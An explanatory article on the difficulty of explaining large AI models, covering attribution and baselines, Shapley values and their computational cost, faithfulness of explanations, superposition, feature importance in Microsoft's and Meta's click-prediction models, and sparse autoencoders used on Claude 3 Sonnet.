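# Why Very Large and Generative AI Models Are Hard to Explain

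## What is being explained, and what grows with the model

Explainable AI, which many researchers call interpretability, is the study of why an AI model gives a particular output. A lender that rejects an applicant may have to tell her why, and an engineer who has found a fault in a model needs to find its cause. With a small model, both can find the answer by inspecting the model itself. Large neural networks contain far too many numbers for that, so researchers have built methods that vary a model's inputs or measure its internal workings and then summarise what mattered. Much of the debate in the field is about what these summaries leave out and how to check them.

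### A model small enough to explain completely

A credit score, with weights invented for this example, starts at 500 points. It adds 2 points for each thousand dollars of yearly income, 6 for each year in the current job and 4 for each year since the applicant opened her oldest account. It subtracts 40 for each missed payment in the past two years and 1.5 for each percentage point of her credit limit in use. The lender approves anyone with 500 or more. The average applicant scores 605. One applicant scores 458, and the lender refuses her.

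| Input | Weight | Applicant | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousand dollars) | +2 | 45 | 50 | −10 |
| Missed payments | −40 | 2 | 0.5 | −60 |
| Years in job | +6 | 3 | 5 | −12 |
| Credit limit in use (%) | −1.5 | 60 | 30 | −45 |
| Age of oldest account (years) | +4 | 5 | 10 | −20 |
| Total | | | | −147 |

Each contribution is the input's weight times the applicant's distance from the average, and the contributions add up to the whole 147-point gap. Missed payments lowered her score the most. We can use the same arithmetic to answer what-if questions. With one fewer missed payment she would score 498 and still be refused, but with none she would score 538 and get the loan. This fully explains how the inputs produced the score, though not whether the weights are fair.

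### Three kinds of feature, and parameters

Income and missed payments are raw features, inputs with a meaning of their own. A language model instead represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called a vector feature or embedding. No single number in the list means anything by itself. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study of very small networks led by the AI company Anthropic, gives an argument for this. If you multiply every word's vector by an invertible matrix, and the weights of the next step by the inverse, the model's outputs stay the same but the numbers in the vectors change. An explanation that gave coordinate 317 a score of 0.4 would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

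Directions in the space can still carry meaning. In a well-known result, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". A learned feature is such a direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Nobody lists these features in advance, and the term has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first, any function of the input, is too loose because it would include "cat plus car". The second allows only features that humans understand, which is too strict because a protein model might pick up a chemical regularity before any chemist does. They used the third, a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron (one unit of a layer), and conceded that it is slightly circular.

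Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. The credit score has five raw features and six parameters (the five weights and the starting 500), so the two counts are easy to confuse. But in a neural network, a single layer that turns 4,096 numbers into another 4,096 has a weight for every input-output pair and a constant for every output, for a total of 16,781,312 parameters. A parameter count in the billions is therefore not a direct count of a model's inputs or of the concepts inside it.

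When explanation gets harder, it is because one of three other quantities has grown: the number of inputs, internal features or possible outputs. A model can have many of one and few of the others. The credit score has five inputs, while a long prompt contains thousands of words and some advertising models take billions of inputs. The credit score has no intermediate steps and therefore no internal features, but other models have perhaps millions. Possible outputs range from a single number to every text or picture the model could produce.

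### Attribution by taking things away

An attribution is a score for how much an input or an internal part contributed to an output. The attributions in the last column of the credit table were read from the formula. When the formula is too long to read, the usual substitute is ablation, which means removing a part, running the model again and measuring how the output changes. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that ablation can be applied to words in a prompt, components inside a network and examples in the training data. Ablating a word takes one more run of the model, but ablating training examples takes much more computation because a model has to be trained again without them.

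Removing an input also requires a neutral replacement value, called the baseline, because the credit score can't be computed from only four inputs. The table used the average applicant as the baseline. With a baseline of zero, the same applicant's income would count as +90 instead of −10 under the same model, so an attribution is incomplete without its baseline.

Choosing a baseline is harder for words, because there is no average word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines the attribution of a token (the word or part of a word that a language model handles as one unit) as the output score for the full text minus the score with a baseline in that token's place. The paper criticizes common baselines, such as a vector of zeros or a random token. A model may never have been trained on such input, so its output may change mostly because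 it handles unfamiliar text erratically, and not because the word is missing. The paper comes from Guide Labs, whose own model avoids the problem because it trains on texts with gaps. The company therefore has an interest in the criticism, but the criticism is sound, and earlier work cited in the paper had already made it.

### Shapley values and what they cost

Ablating inputs one at a time works for the credit score because no input changes the effect of another. Suppose the lender adds a rule that subtracts 60 points from anyone who has missed a payment and uses more than half of her credit limit. Removing either the missed payments or the heavy card use restores all 60 points, so ablation attributes 60 points to each, or 120 in total for a 60-point penalty.

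The Shapley value, which game theorists devised for dividing a joint payoff among players, repairs this. Add the inputs one by one, in every possible order, and note how far the output moves when the input of interest arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of those movements. Under the new rule, missed payments move the penalty by nothing when they come before card use and by 60 when they come after it, which averages to 30. Card use also gets 30, and the sum is right. In general, for n inputs, the value of input i is

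φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The term v(S) is the model's expected output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest vary as they do in the data, so a distribution replaces the single baseline. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) studies this version, which practitioners call SHAP. The values always add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output. For the original credit score, with independent inputs, the second bracket is the same for every S, and the Shapley values are the last column of the table.

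The sum over sets becomes slow to compute as inputs are added, because each one doubles the number of combinations. Five inputs have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and 20 have 1,048,576, which a computer trying a million a second would finish in about a second. A thousand inputs, the length of a two-page prompt, have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 302 digits.

Exact Shapley values can be computed efficiently for some models with many inputs. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that if the inputs are statistically independent, computing these values is essentially no harder than computing the model's average output. Their proof avoids going through the combinations one by one. The formula uses only the total of v over all sets of each size, and there are n + 1 sizes. Those totals are the coefficients of a polynomial. Averaging the model's output under suitably shifted input probabilities gives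 the polynomial's value at a chosen point. Given enough points, solving for the coefficients takes on the order of n³ steps, or about a billion for a thousand inputs.

Whether exact Shapley values are feasible to compute depends on whether the average is easy to compute. Both are feasible for linear regression, decision trees and sums of many trees. For logistic regression and neural networks with sigmoid units, the problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a difficult logic puzzle, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. Logistic regression is the credit score plus a final step that converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1, and that step alone makes exact computation intractable as the number of inputs grows. A lender could avoid the problem by explaining the total before it is converted. The explanation target, meaning the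 quantity that an explanation accounts for, can therefore matter more than the model's size. Explaining a linear score with a billion independent inputs takes about a billion multiplications, one for each input.

Real inputs are seldom independent, though. For example, people with higher incomes tend to have older accounts. With even the simplest form of dependence that Van den Broeck and colleagues considered, the problem is hard for a model that only returns one of its inputs. It is also hard when the data set itself serves as the distribution, which undercut the claim by TreeSHAP's developers that their popular algorithm was exact and fast for decision trees. These are all worst-case results about exact values. In practice people approximate, and Van den Broeck and colleagues warn that the approximations tend to rest on simplifying assumptions that can produce odd explanations.

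### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two standards for judging explanations that earlier work often confused. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one reflects how the model actually reached its prediction. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with the model's computation. They think this may be the worst case, since the judge takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning and the mistake has legal consequences.

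Asking people to rate explanations cannot reveal whether the explanations misrepresent the model, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need them. Showing that explanations help people make better decisions is not enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the highlighted words more than the punctuation and make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents how the model works.

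A better check is to erase or replace the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. Butler and colleagues describe an explanation that failed such a check. They gave GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller and older models, a version of the trolley problem, the ethics puzzle about diverting a runaway tram, that they had altered to have one clearly correct answer. The model gave that answer only 8% of the time. SHAP attributed the failures to individual occurrences of the word "trolley", but replacing the word with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. The team's own method, SPEX, looks for groups of words that matter jointly, and it picked out two occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four words with synonyms almost eliminated the failures. SPEX can handle thousands of inputs because it assumes that only a few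 small groups matter, so its explanations are only as good as that assumption. This is a single example chosen by the people who built the method, but it clearly shows that plausible scores for single words can miss how the words act together.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be strictly faithful. An explanation shorter than the computation has to omit something, so it will differ from the computation on some input. They prefer to judge faithfulness by degree, for a given task or kind of input. Madsen and colleagues propose measuring this by using the attribution to predict the effect of an ablation, running the ablation, and calculating the error. They use a baseline that was included in the model's training. The credit score has no error on this test because its explanation is the whole computation.

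### More features than dimensions

A different obstacle to attributing an output to internal parts is that nobody knows at the start what the parts are. Elhage and colleagues observe that in large language models, neurons, the obvious candidates, seldom match one clean concept, and many respond to several unrelated ones. The explanation they examine is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions.

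Without overlap, a layer of three numbers could hold only three concepts, such as "cat" on the first axis, "dog" on the second and one more on the third (an illustration from *Representational Capacity*, 2026). With overlap, a layer of two numbers, which is a plane, can hold three features A, B and C if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Each feature is read back by projecting the activation onto its direction. If only A is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 (the cosine of 120 degrees) for B and C. Many neural networks then apply ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, so the readings become 1, 0 and 0, which correctly show that only A is active.

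Features interfere with each other when they are active together. If A and B are both at strength 1, each reads 0.5. If all three are at 1, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as if no feature were active. The arrangement is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Many concepts are sparse. For example, most words in most texts do not refer to Martin Luther King.

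Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to see whether such arrangements arise without anyone designing them. One network had to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and reconstruct all five. When the features were active most of the time, it kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spaced as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calculates the interference in the pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when two neighbours are active at strength 1, each is read as 1.31 instead of 1.

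A space with n dimensions can hold at most n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n, for any fixed tolerance. This is because the cosine between two random directions is a sum of n small products, some positive and some negative, which mostly cancel. The cosine's size is typically about 1/√n, a rate that *SynthSAEBench* (2026) also gives for the random feature directions in its artificial data. That is about 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. Much larger cosines are so rare that one can draw a very large number of random directions before any two are far from perpendicular. A standard bound guarantees that 10,000 dimensions have room for more than 70 billion directions, with every pair within six degrees of a right angle.

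Even when a model has room for the feature directions, a decoder may not be able to read them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, compares two kinds of decoder. A single linear map that must recover every combination of active features needs an activation width close to the square of the number of features active at once. A decoder that searches for the sparsest combination consistent with the activation can work with a width roughly proportional to that number. Both results assume that the directions are known, but in a trained network researchers have to estimate them, often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a long list.

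Elhage and colleagues themselves called it very unclear how far their toy results generalise to real networks, and the question remains open. A neuron that responds to several concepts does not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues note that this also happens when concepts lie along perpendicular directions that are not aligned with the neurons. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) offers evidence, from a fairly small set of features with human ratings, that related concepts overlap in meaningful ways. Overlap may therefore not be due only to crowding, and some of what looks like interference may be information.

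### From one label to a whole text

A classifier picks one option from a fixed list. In *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, Schneider (2024) puts the size of that output at one bit for a yes-or-no decision and a few dozen bits at most, compared with thousands to millions for a generated text or image. Most language models generate text one token at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text. Diffusion models, common in image generation, start from random noise and remove a little of it in each of many steps until a picture remains. Some language models similarly start from a text of blanks and fill it in. Because of the random draws, the same prompt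 can produce different answers on different runs. Anyone who asks why a model wrote a particular answer must therefore first choose what to explain, such as the probability of one token, the probability of the entire answer, or a property such as its tone. An explanation of one may not hold for the others.

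## Click-prediction models with billions of inputs

A click-prediction model estimates how likely someone is to click on a search result or an advertisement. Its output is a single probability, so it is easy to choose what to explain. The inputs make the model hard to explain, because engineers often give every pair of words, every web address and every user its own input. The people who most often need explanations are the engineers who maintain these models, who want to find faults and decide which inputs are useful enough to keep.

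### A search model with nine billion features

Microsoft's blog post *Make Every feature Binary* (Chen, Dubut and colleagues, 2021) describes MEB, a model that helped the Bing search engine rank its results. In 2021, MEB ran on every Bing search, alongside language models. It is unclear whether Bing still uses it. Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results*, last updated in March 2025, explains Bing's ranking without mentioning MEB.

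Every input to MEB is a raw feature that is either on or off. Suppose someone searches for "Microsoft Windows" and one candidate page is titled "Explore Windows 10 OS Computer Apps More Microsoft". One feature is on because the query contains "Microsoft" and the title contains "Explore". Other features pair two-word phrases, or the entire query with the entire title. The feature QueryLength_2 is on because the query has two words, and each web address has its own feature. More than 200 billion such features are possible. The training algorithm discards those that contribute little, leaving 9 billion in the version Microsoft described.

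To make a prediction, MEB looks up an embedding of 15 numbers for each feature that is on. It adds up the embeddings within each of 49 groups of features and joins the sums into one list of 49 × 15 = 735 numbers. Two dense layers, in which every unit takes in all the numbers from the step before, turn this list into the probability of a click. The embeddings contain 9 billion × 15 = 135 billion parameters, which is roughly the total for the whole model, so the dense layers must be tiny by comparison.

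MEB has nearly as many parameters as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which has 175 billion, but it uses them differently. *Unified Embedding* (Coleman, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, puts GPT-3's embedding table at only about 0.63 billion parameters. Most of the rest are in the layers that process the text. In search and advertising models, the embedding tables are typically 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than the layers. A number in MEB's table affects a prediction only if its feature is on.

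Some of what MEB learned is easy to understand. It linked "Hotmail" in a query with "Microsoft Outlook" on a page because Microsoft had renamed its Hotmail email service. It also linked "Fox31" with "KDVR", the call sign of a Denver television channel that broadcasts under the Fox brand. It learned negative links too, such as that people who search for "baseball" usually don't click on pages about hockey.

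The usual alternative to MEB was a smaller model, a set of decision trees with thousands of handcrafted numerical features. One of these features might count how often a query word occurs on the page, without recording which word it is. MEB's individual features are more specific and more meaningful to a human reader. Microsoft also found that such a smaller model stopped improving after one month of search data, while MEB was still improving after three years of data.

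But nobody could read the whole model this way. At one feature per second, 9 billion features would take about 285 years, and reading them all would still leave out the dense layers. Because of those layers, the Hotmail feature has no fixed weight, unlike missed payments in the credit score. MEB adds the feature's 15 numbers to those of other features in the same group, and the effect on the probability depends on the other numbers in the list of 735. Microsoft's engineers chose the four learned relationships they published and did not explain how they had measured them.

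### Explaining one prediction is much cheaper

The query "Microsoft Windows" contains two single words and one two-word phrase. The title in the example contains eight words and seven two-word phrases. If MEB pairs each of the three items in the query with each of the 15 in the title, the title activates at most 45 pair features. A page with a thousand words of text would add about 6,000 more. Together, these are less than one in a million of MEB's features, and their embeddings contain about 90,000 of its 135 billion parameters. Of the remaining parameters, only those in the dense layers were used in this prediction.

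Ablation takes little compute here as well. Switching a feature off requires only subtracting its 15 numbers from its group's sum and rerunning the two dense layers. Testing all 6,000 active features takes 6,000 runs of a small network. The baseline also seems unproblematic, since nearly every feature is normally off.

If we switch off only the feature that pairs "Microsoft" in the query with "Explore" in the title, we get an input that no real query and page could produce, because the features that remain on still imply that both words are there. Deleting the word "Microsoft" from the query makes more sense, because it switches off all the word's pairings together and is closer to what a person would want to know. Exact Shapley values are still impractical to compute, even for a coarse explanation, because 49 groups have 2⁴⁹ combinations, or about 563 trillion, for a single prediction.

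An explanation of MEB also applies to only one day's version of the model, because every day the system trained it further on the latest clicks and deleted features that had not appeared for 500 days. Anyone who asks in June why a page ranked first in March needs the March version and a record of its inputs. MEB took up 720 gigabytes of memory, so a year of daily copies would fill about 263 terabytes. A large company could store that, so this is mostly a problem of record-keeping.

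Coarser explanations stay accurate for longer. *Intelligent Embedding Pruning for Large-Scale Recommendation Models* (Khazane, Saad-Falco and colleagues, 2026) ranked the features of three models at Meta by importance, then again after retraining. A feature here is a whole category, such as "post ID", not one particular post. After a month, 9% to 12% of the top 100 features had changed, and after two months 20% to 34% had, with the most change in the largest model. A monthly list of the features that matter most overall is therefore reasonably safe, but we can't tell from these results how fast a single link, such as the one between Hotmail and Outlook, might change.

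### How Meta looks for corrupted inputs

Engineers can repair a model without understanding all of it. *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta uses ablation to find broken inputs in its advertising models. Such a model can have thousands of features, which come from hundreds of data pipelines or from other models. If a broken pipeline raises an advertisement's predicted click probability, the system shows that advertisement more often, few people click on it, and the model trains on the results. One bad feature can therefore distort the training data for later versions of the model.

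The alarm is simple. Meta divides the number of clicks a model predicted by the number that occurred, and investigates when the ratio is far from 1. To find suspects, the team takes a sample of advertisements from the time of the alarm and another from the same hour on the previous day. (Comparing with the previous hour gave noisier results, because some features follow a daily cycle.) It runs both samples through the same saved copy of the model, which has trained on neither, and replaces one feature at a time with a baseline. The local importance of a feature for one advertisement is

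w = log(p̃ / p), if the model predicts a click

w = log((1 − p̃) / (1 − p)), otherwise

Here p is the original probability and p̃ is the probability with the baseline in place. Real outcomes take minutes or hours to arrive, so the team uses the model's own prediction instead, counting it as a click if p is above a fixed threshold. Apart from its sign, w is how much the replacement would raise the model's training loss if that prediction were correct.

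With a threshold of 0.5, for example, w is −0.29 if a replacement lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.6, and −0.12 if it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.2. A simpler score, the relative change in probability, would be 25% in the first case and 100% in the second. The logarithmic score gives less weight to changes among advertisements that the model still considers unlikely to get a click.

The baseline is a fixed number for a numerical feature, a special "unknown" value for a categorical one and a vector of zeros for an embedding. The model receives these values in training whenever data are missing. This largely answers the objection from Madsen and colleagues that a model may not have been trained on vectors of zeros, although training includes few examples of the baseline for a feature that is rarely missing. The baselines also stay the same in both periods. If they followed the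 current average, an ordinary seasonal shift in the data could look like a fault.

The next step combines the scores for all the advertisements in a sample into one global importance for each feature:

I = c × median of |w|, over the advertisements where w is not zero

The factor c, called the coverage, is the share of advertisements for which w is not zero. Suppose a feature has scores of 0, 0, 0, 0.2 and −0.4 on five advertisements. The median of all five absolute values would be 0, as if the feature had no effect. In the formula, the coverage is 0.4 and the median absolute value of the two nonzero scores is 0.3, so the importance is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Using the median also limits the influence of a few extreme scores. The team then ranks the features by how much their importance changed between the two periods, and an expert investigates the top 30.

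Meta uses 10,000 advertisements per sample, a number it chose by checking that the results were stable. With about 1,000 features and two periods, this takes 10,000 × 1,000 × 2 = 20 million runs of the model. The runs are independent, so many machines can share them.

### Eleven test cases

Vishnampet and colleagues tested the method on 11 cases with known corruptions. They compared it with a method that needs no extra runs and ranks features by how much their correlation with the model's predictions changed. The table shows how many corrupted features each method placed in its top 30.

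| Case | Corruption | Corrupted | Ablation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Double a number | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Cube a number | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Set a category to a constant | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Blank random features everywhere | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | Blank random features in half the examples | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | Blank two important and two unimportant features everywhere | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | The same in half the examples | 4 | 2 | 1 |
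| 8 | Remove a random half of a list of IDs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | Remove the most recent half of a list of IDs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | Set the weights in a list of IDs to zero | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | Damage the encoding of two embeddings | 2 | 2 | not tested |
| | Total | 22 | 15 | 7 of 20 |

Ablation found 15 of 22 corrupted features, a recall of 68%. Results for correlation cover only the first ten cases, where it found 35% of the corrupted features and ablation found 65% (13 of 20). Ablation placed at least one corrupted feature in the top 30 in every case, while correlation did so in five of ten. Finding one is often enough, because features that break together usually have a common cause.

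The comparison is small, and ten of the cases are simulations on the same data. Correlation was at a disadvantage in some cases. It doesn't change when every value of a feature doubles or halves, so it can detect such a fault only if the predictions change in some less regular way. For lists of IDs, the correlation method used only each list's length, which halves in cases 8 and 9. Correlation did better in case 5, where it found all three features and ablation found one.

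Most of the corrupted features that ablation missed had mattered little before they broke, so the misses are less serious than the recall suggests. When the team completely blanked features from the less important half, predictions changed by 0.12% on average and by 1% at most. Ablation worked less well as a continuous alarm. Too many of its alerts were not about corrupted features, because importance also shifts when people's behaviour changes. Meta still kept the continuous scores because having them ready saves time when another alarm goes off.

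Case 11 re-creates a fault that Meta had in production. Another model produced two embeddings of 1,024 numbers each. To save space, the system rounded each number to 16 bits and packed each embedding into 256 64-bit integers, with four numbers in each integer. The corruption divided every integer by ten and rounded down. This scrambled the bits of the four numbers inside, including the bits that determine each number's size, rather than dividing each number by ten. After decoding, the length (norm) of the embeddings was 30,000 times what it should have been, and the average prediction fell by 8.81%.

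Both features had been unimportant before, but the importance of one rose from 0.0029 to 0.6282 and that of the other from 0.0082 to 1.1794, making them the two highest-ranked features. The engineers then added a normalisation step that rescales values before the model combines its embeddings with other features, so that a similar fault would do less damage. The explanation was useful even though it only identified the two features and did not describe how the model used them.

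### What vector features add to the difficulty

A single coordinate of an embedding has no meaning on its own, so an engineer has to score the whole vector. A tutorial for Captum, the open-source software that Meta's team used for ablation, does this for a small advertising model with 13 numerical features and 26 categorical ones. The model represents each categorical feature as 16 numbers. The tutorial calculates a score for every number, then adds up the 16 scores for each categorical feature.

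It uses a method called integrated gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. The method moves from the baseline to the actual input in small steps, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the distance. Choosing a baseline is harder for vectors because no vector is obviously neutral. With every input set to zero, the model in the tutorial predicts a click with a score of 0.2. Attributions from that baseline explain why an advertisement scored above or below 0.2, not why the model predicts that a click is more likely than not.

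The tutorial also examines 497 advertisements for which the model predicted a click with near certainty. Setting all the categorical vectors to zero turned every one of these predictions into "no click", while setting the numerical features to zero left 99% of them as clicks. The numerical features were much more prominent in a broader sample of 1,100 advertisements, so how important they appear depends on which predictions one explains as well as on the baseline.

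In *FairFS*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue that a baseline should favour neither outcome and should be close to the actual input. They tested several baselines on a model trained on data from the advertising company Criteo. The average embedding gave an output of 0.293, well below the neutral 0.5. The zero vector came much closer to neutral, although they elsewhere describe it as biased towards clicks. In Captum's model, which was also trained on Criteo data, the zero vector gave 0.2. A zero vector may therefore be neutral in one model and not in another, so it is worth checking in each model.

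Wang and colleagues instead replace each vector with the average of all the feature vectors for the same advertisement. This gave a nearly neutral output and helped them choose better features when they could keep only a few. But the average mixes vectors for different features, such as a city and a device, and such mixtures never occurred in training. Meta preferred baselines familiar from training to neutral ones. That seems right for Meta's purpose, because only the change between the two periods matters, and a bias that affects both equally does little harm.

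Even a perfectly accurate score for an embedding leaves much unexplained if the embedding comes from another model. In case 11, engineers learned from the ranking which upstream output to inspect. If the embedding had been intact, a high score would have meant only that something in the upstream model's summary mattered. To find out what, they would have had to explain the upstream model too, including any embeddings it receives.

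Shared tables cause another problem, because many products can end up with the same vector. A shop may have tens of billions of product IDs, too many for each to have its own vector. Engineers therefore often use hashing, which assigns each ID to one row of a smaller table, effectively at random. If 10 billion IDs share 100 million rows, each row represents 100 products on average, and a model that looks up only that row cannot distinguish them by ID. MEB avoided this by storing 15 numbers for each of its 9 billion features, or 135 billion numbers in total.

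Coleman and colleagues go further and let different kinds of feature share one table, so the row for a product might also represent a website. They found this does less damage than one might expect. The network multiplies a row by different weights depending on which feature it represents. If those sets of weights are nearly perpendicular, the same row can hold separate information for the product and the website. In a simple model trained on Criteo's data, the weights became nearly perpendicular. By 2023 Google had used the method in more than a dozen search, advertising and recommendation systems.

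Meta also has an advertising model in which several features can share a table. The model has about a trillion parameters and has run on Instagram since the last quarter of 2025. The pruning method of Khazane and colleagues maps all the less important IDs in a table to one shared row. If an explanation of a model pruned this way lists the post ID as important, the model may have used only the fact that the post was one of the less common ones.

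Ablation still works when products share a row, because it measures how the row affected a particular prediction. But we can no longer interpret the row as what the model learned about a single product.

### From billions of features to a few thousand

Meta's 1,000 features and MEB's 9 billion are counted differently. Meta counts "advertisement ID" as one feature, even though such a field can have hundreds of billions of possible values, while in MEB's total each value is a separate feature. Grouping values into fields makes an importance ranking short enough to compute and read. The three models that Khazane and colleagues studied take up between 80 gigabytes and 1.1 terabytes but have only 423 to 1,012 categorical fields.

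Microsoft publicly lists six main parameters that Bing uses to rank pages, roughly in order of importance: relevance, quality and credibility, user engagement, freshness, location and language, and page load time. It says their relative importance can vary from search to search. The list gives the public a fair idea of what Bing rewards, but a website owner could not use it to find out why a page ranked fourth.

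Averaging can hide a group's effects when they cancel out. If a group raises the click probability by 0.2 in half of all searches and lowers it by 0.2 in the other half, its average effect is zero. Meta's formula avoids this by taking absolute values, but then the ranking no longer shows whether a feature's effect was positive or negative.

Averages also hide features that matter to only a few people. Suppose one feature affects 1% of advertisements with a typical score of 0.5, and another affects all of them with a score of 0.02. Meta's formula gives the first an importance of 0.005 and the second 0.02, so the first ranks lower even though its effect is 25 times as large where it applies. One remedy, described in *Cost-Aware Agentic Feature Optimization System for Fleet-Scale Ranking Models* (2026), is to train and score a separate model on a small but valuable part of the traffic, such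 as the users who bring in the most revenue, but this helps only the groups that someone thought to examine.

The choice of groups also matters. One could group MEB's features by type, with all pairs of a query word and a title word together, or by word, with every feature that contains "Hotmail" together. An engineer checking a data pipeline would want a ranking by type, while a person asking why a page appeared for her search would want a ranking by word, and neither ranking can be worked out from the other.

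### Shuffling, Shapley sampling and gradients

Many companies estimate a feature's importance by randomly shuffling its values among a batch of examples and measuring how much worse the predictions become. This needs no artificial baseline, because every replacement is a real value from the data. But it underrates features that carry the same information. Suppose a model receives a user's country and language, and either one alone would reduce its loss by 0.10, with no further gain from having both. Shuffling either one changes nothing if the model can rely on the other, so both can seem useless.

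Shapley values would give each of them 0.05. Engineers approximate these values by Shapley sampling, which uses a random selection of the possible feature orders. A single order for 1,000 features takes about 1,000 runs per example, as many as ablating each feature once. With 100 orders, Meta's 20 million runs would become 2 billion.

Khazane and colleagues compared shuffling and Shapley sampling as ways to find unimportant features, whose embedding tables they could shrink to save memory. On a 390-gigabyte model, the version pruned using shuffling predicted better and varied less between runs. They suspect that Shapley sampling needed far more data than they gave it, and they did not try it for pruning the other two models. The result therefore favours shuffling when computation is limited, but leaves open which method would be better with more. They also used Shapley sampling to measure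 how fast feature rankings change, so some of the month-to-month change they reported may be noise.

Shuffling was practical even for these large models. The team used about a million examples for each day of training data, which added 4% to 11% to the training time. The results allowed one model to train on 80 graphics processors instead of 112.

Gradients are faster still, because one backward pass through a network gives the gradients for all features at once. But the gradient at a single point can give a very inaccurate estimate of the effect of a large change. Wang and colleagues give the example of the loss x² + 3, which falls by 9 when x falls from 3 to 0. The gradient at x = 3 is 6, and multiplying it by the distance of 3 gives an estimated fall of 18. The gradient at x = 0 is zero, which gives an estimate of no change. Multiplying the distance by the average gradient between the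 two points gives the correct 9, so their method uses gradients at several points. They also criticise methods that give each feature an adjustable multiplier and treat the multiplier's size as the feature's importance, because later layers can shrink what the multiplier has enlarged.

They tested their method for a week against an older method that uses multipliers, on an advertising platform with more than a hundred million users. For click prediction, they removed 23% of the features. Revenue per thousand advertisements shown was 1.35% higher than with the older method's selection, and response time fell by 20%. For predicting purchases and similar actions, they removed 40% of the features, revenue did not change, and response time fell by 5.4%. *LeAP* (2026), which replaces random shuffling with a learned version, reports a similar result from a system that handles a billion requests.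 Its developers removed more than 3,600 input dimensions, over 30% of the total, without harming the business.

These are good reasons to use importance scores for choosing features, but they are weak evidence that the scores are faithful. A model retrained without the user's country can learn to rely on the user's language instead. It may then predict just as well, even if the original model relied heavily on the country.

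## Listing the features inside Claude 3 Sonnet

Microsoft's engineers defined and named MEB's features before training, but the features a language model learns have no names, and nobody knows how many there are. Researchers have tried to list them with sparse autoencoders. In May 2024 Anthropic published such a list for Claude 3 Sonnet, the medium-sized commercial model it had released that March. The study found millions of features, and its results also provide a way to estimate how long a complete list would be.

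### Why neurons make a poor list

The simplest list would have one entry per neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The team first tried to train models whose neurons each had one meaning. They made neurons fire so rarely that superposition could not arise, but the neurons still mixed concepts, because training can achieve a lower loss by giving a neuron two meanings instead of one. For example, suppose there are four equally common kinds of text, each followed by a different word, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for the first kind, the model predicts that word with certainty and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, so its average loss is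 ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for the first two kinds, the model always guesses between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

So the team left the language model as it was and trained sparse autoencoders on its activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. These features were much easier to interpret than the neurons, but it was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people used.

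### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two layers, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation x, the list of D numbers that the language model has computed for one token, and calculates a strength for each of F features:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of D learned weights and bᵢ is a learned constant. When ReLU sets the strength to zero, the feature is inactive. F is usually much larger than D.

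The decoder tries to rebuild the activation from the strengths. Each feature has a direction dᵢ, which is another list of D learned numbers, and c is a constant vector:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average, over many tokens, of

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to describe each activation with few features. Each strength is multiplied by |dᵢ|, the length of the direction, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. The loss doesn't measure what a feature means, so people work that out afterwards by looking at the texts on which the feature is most active.

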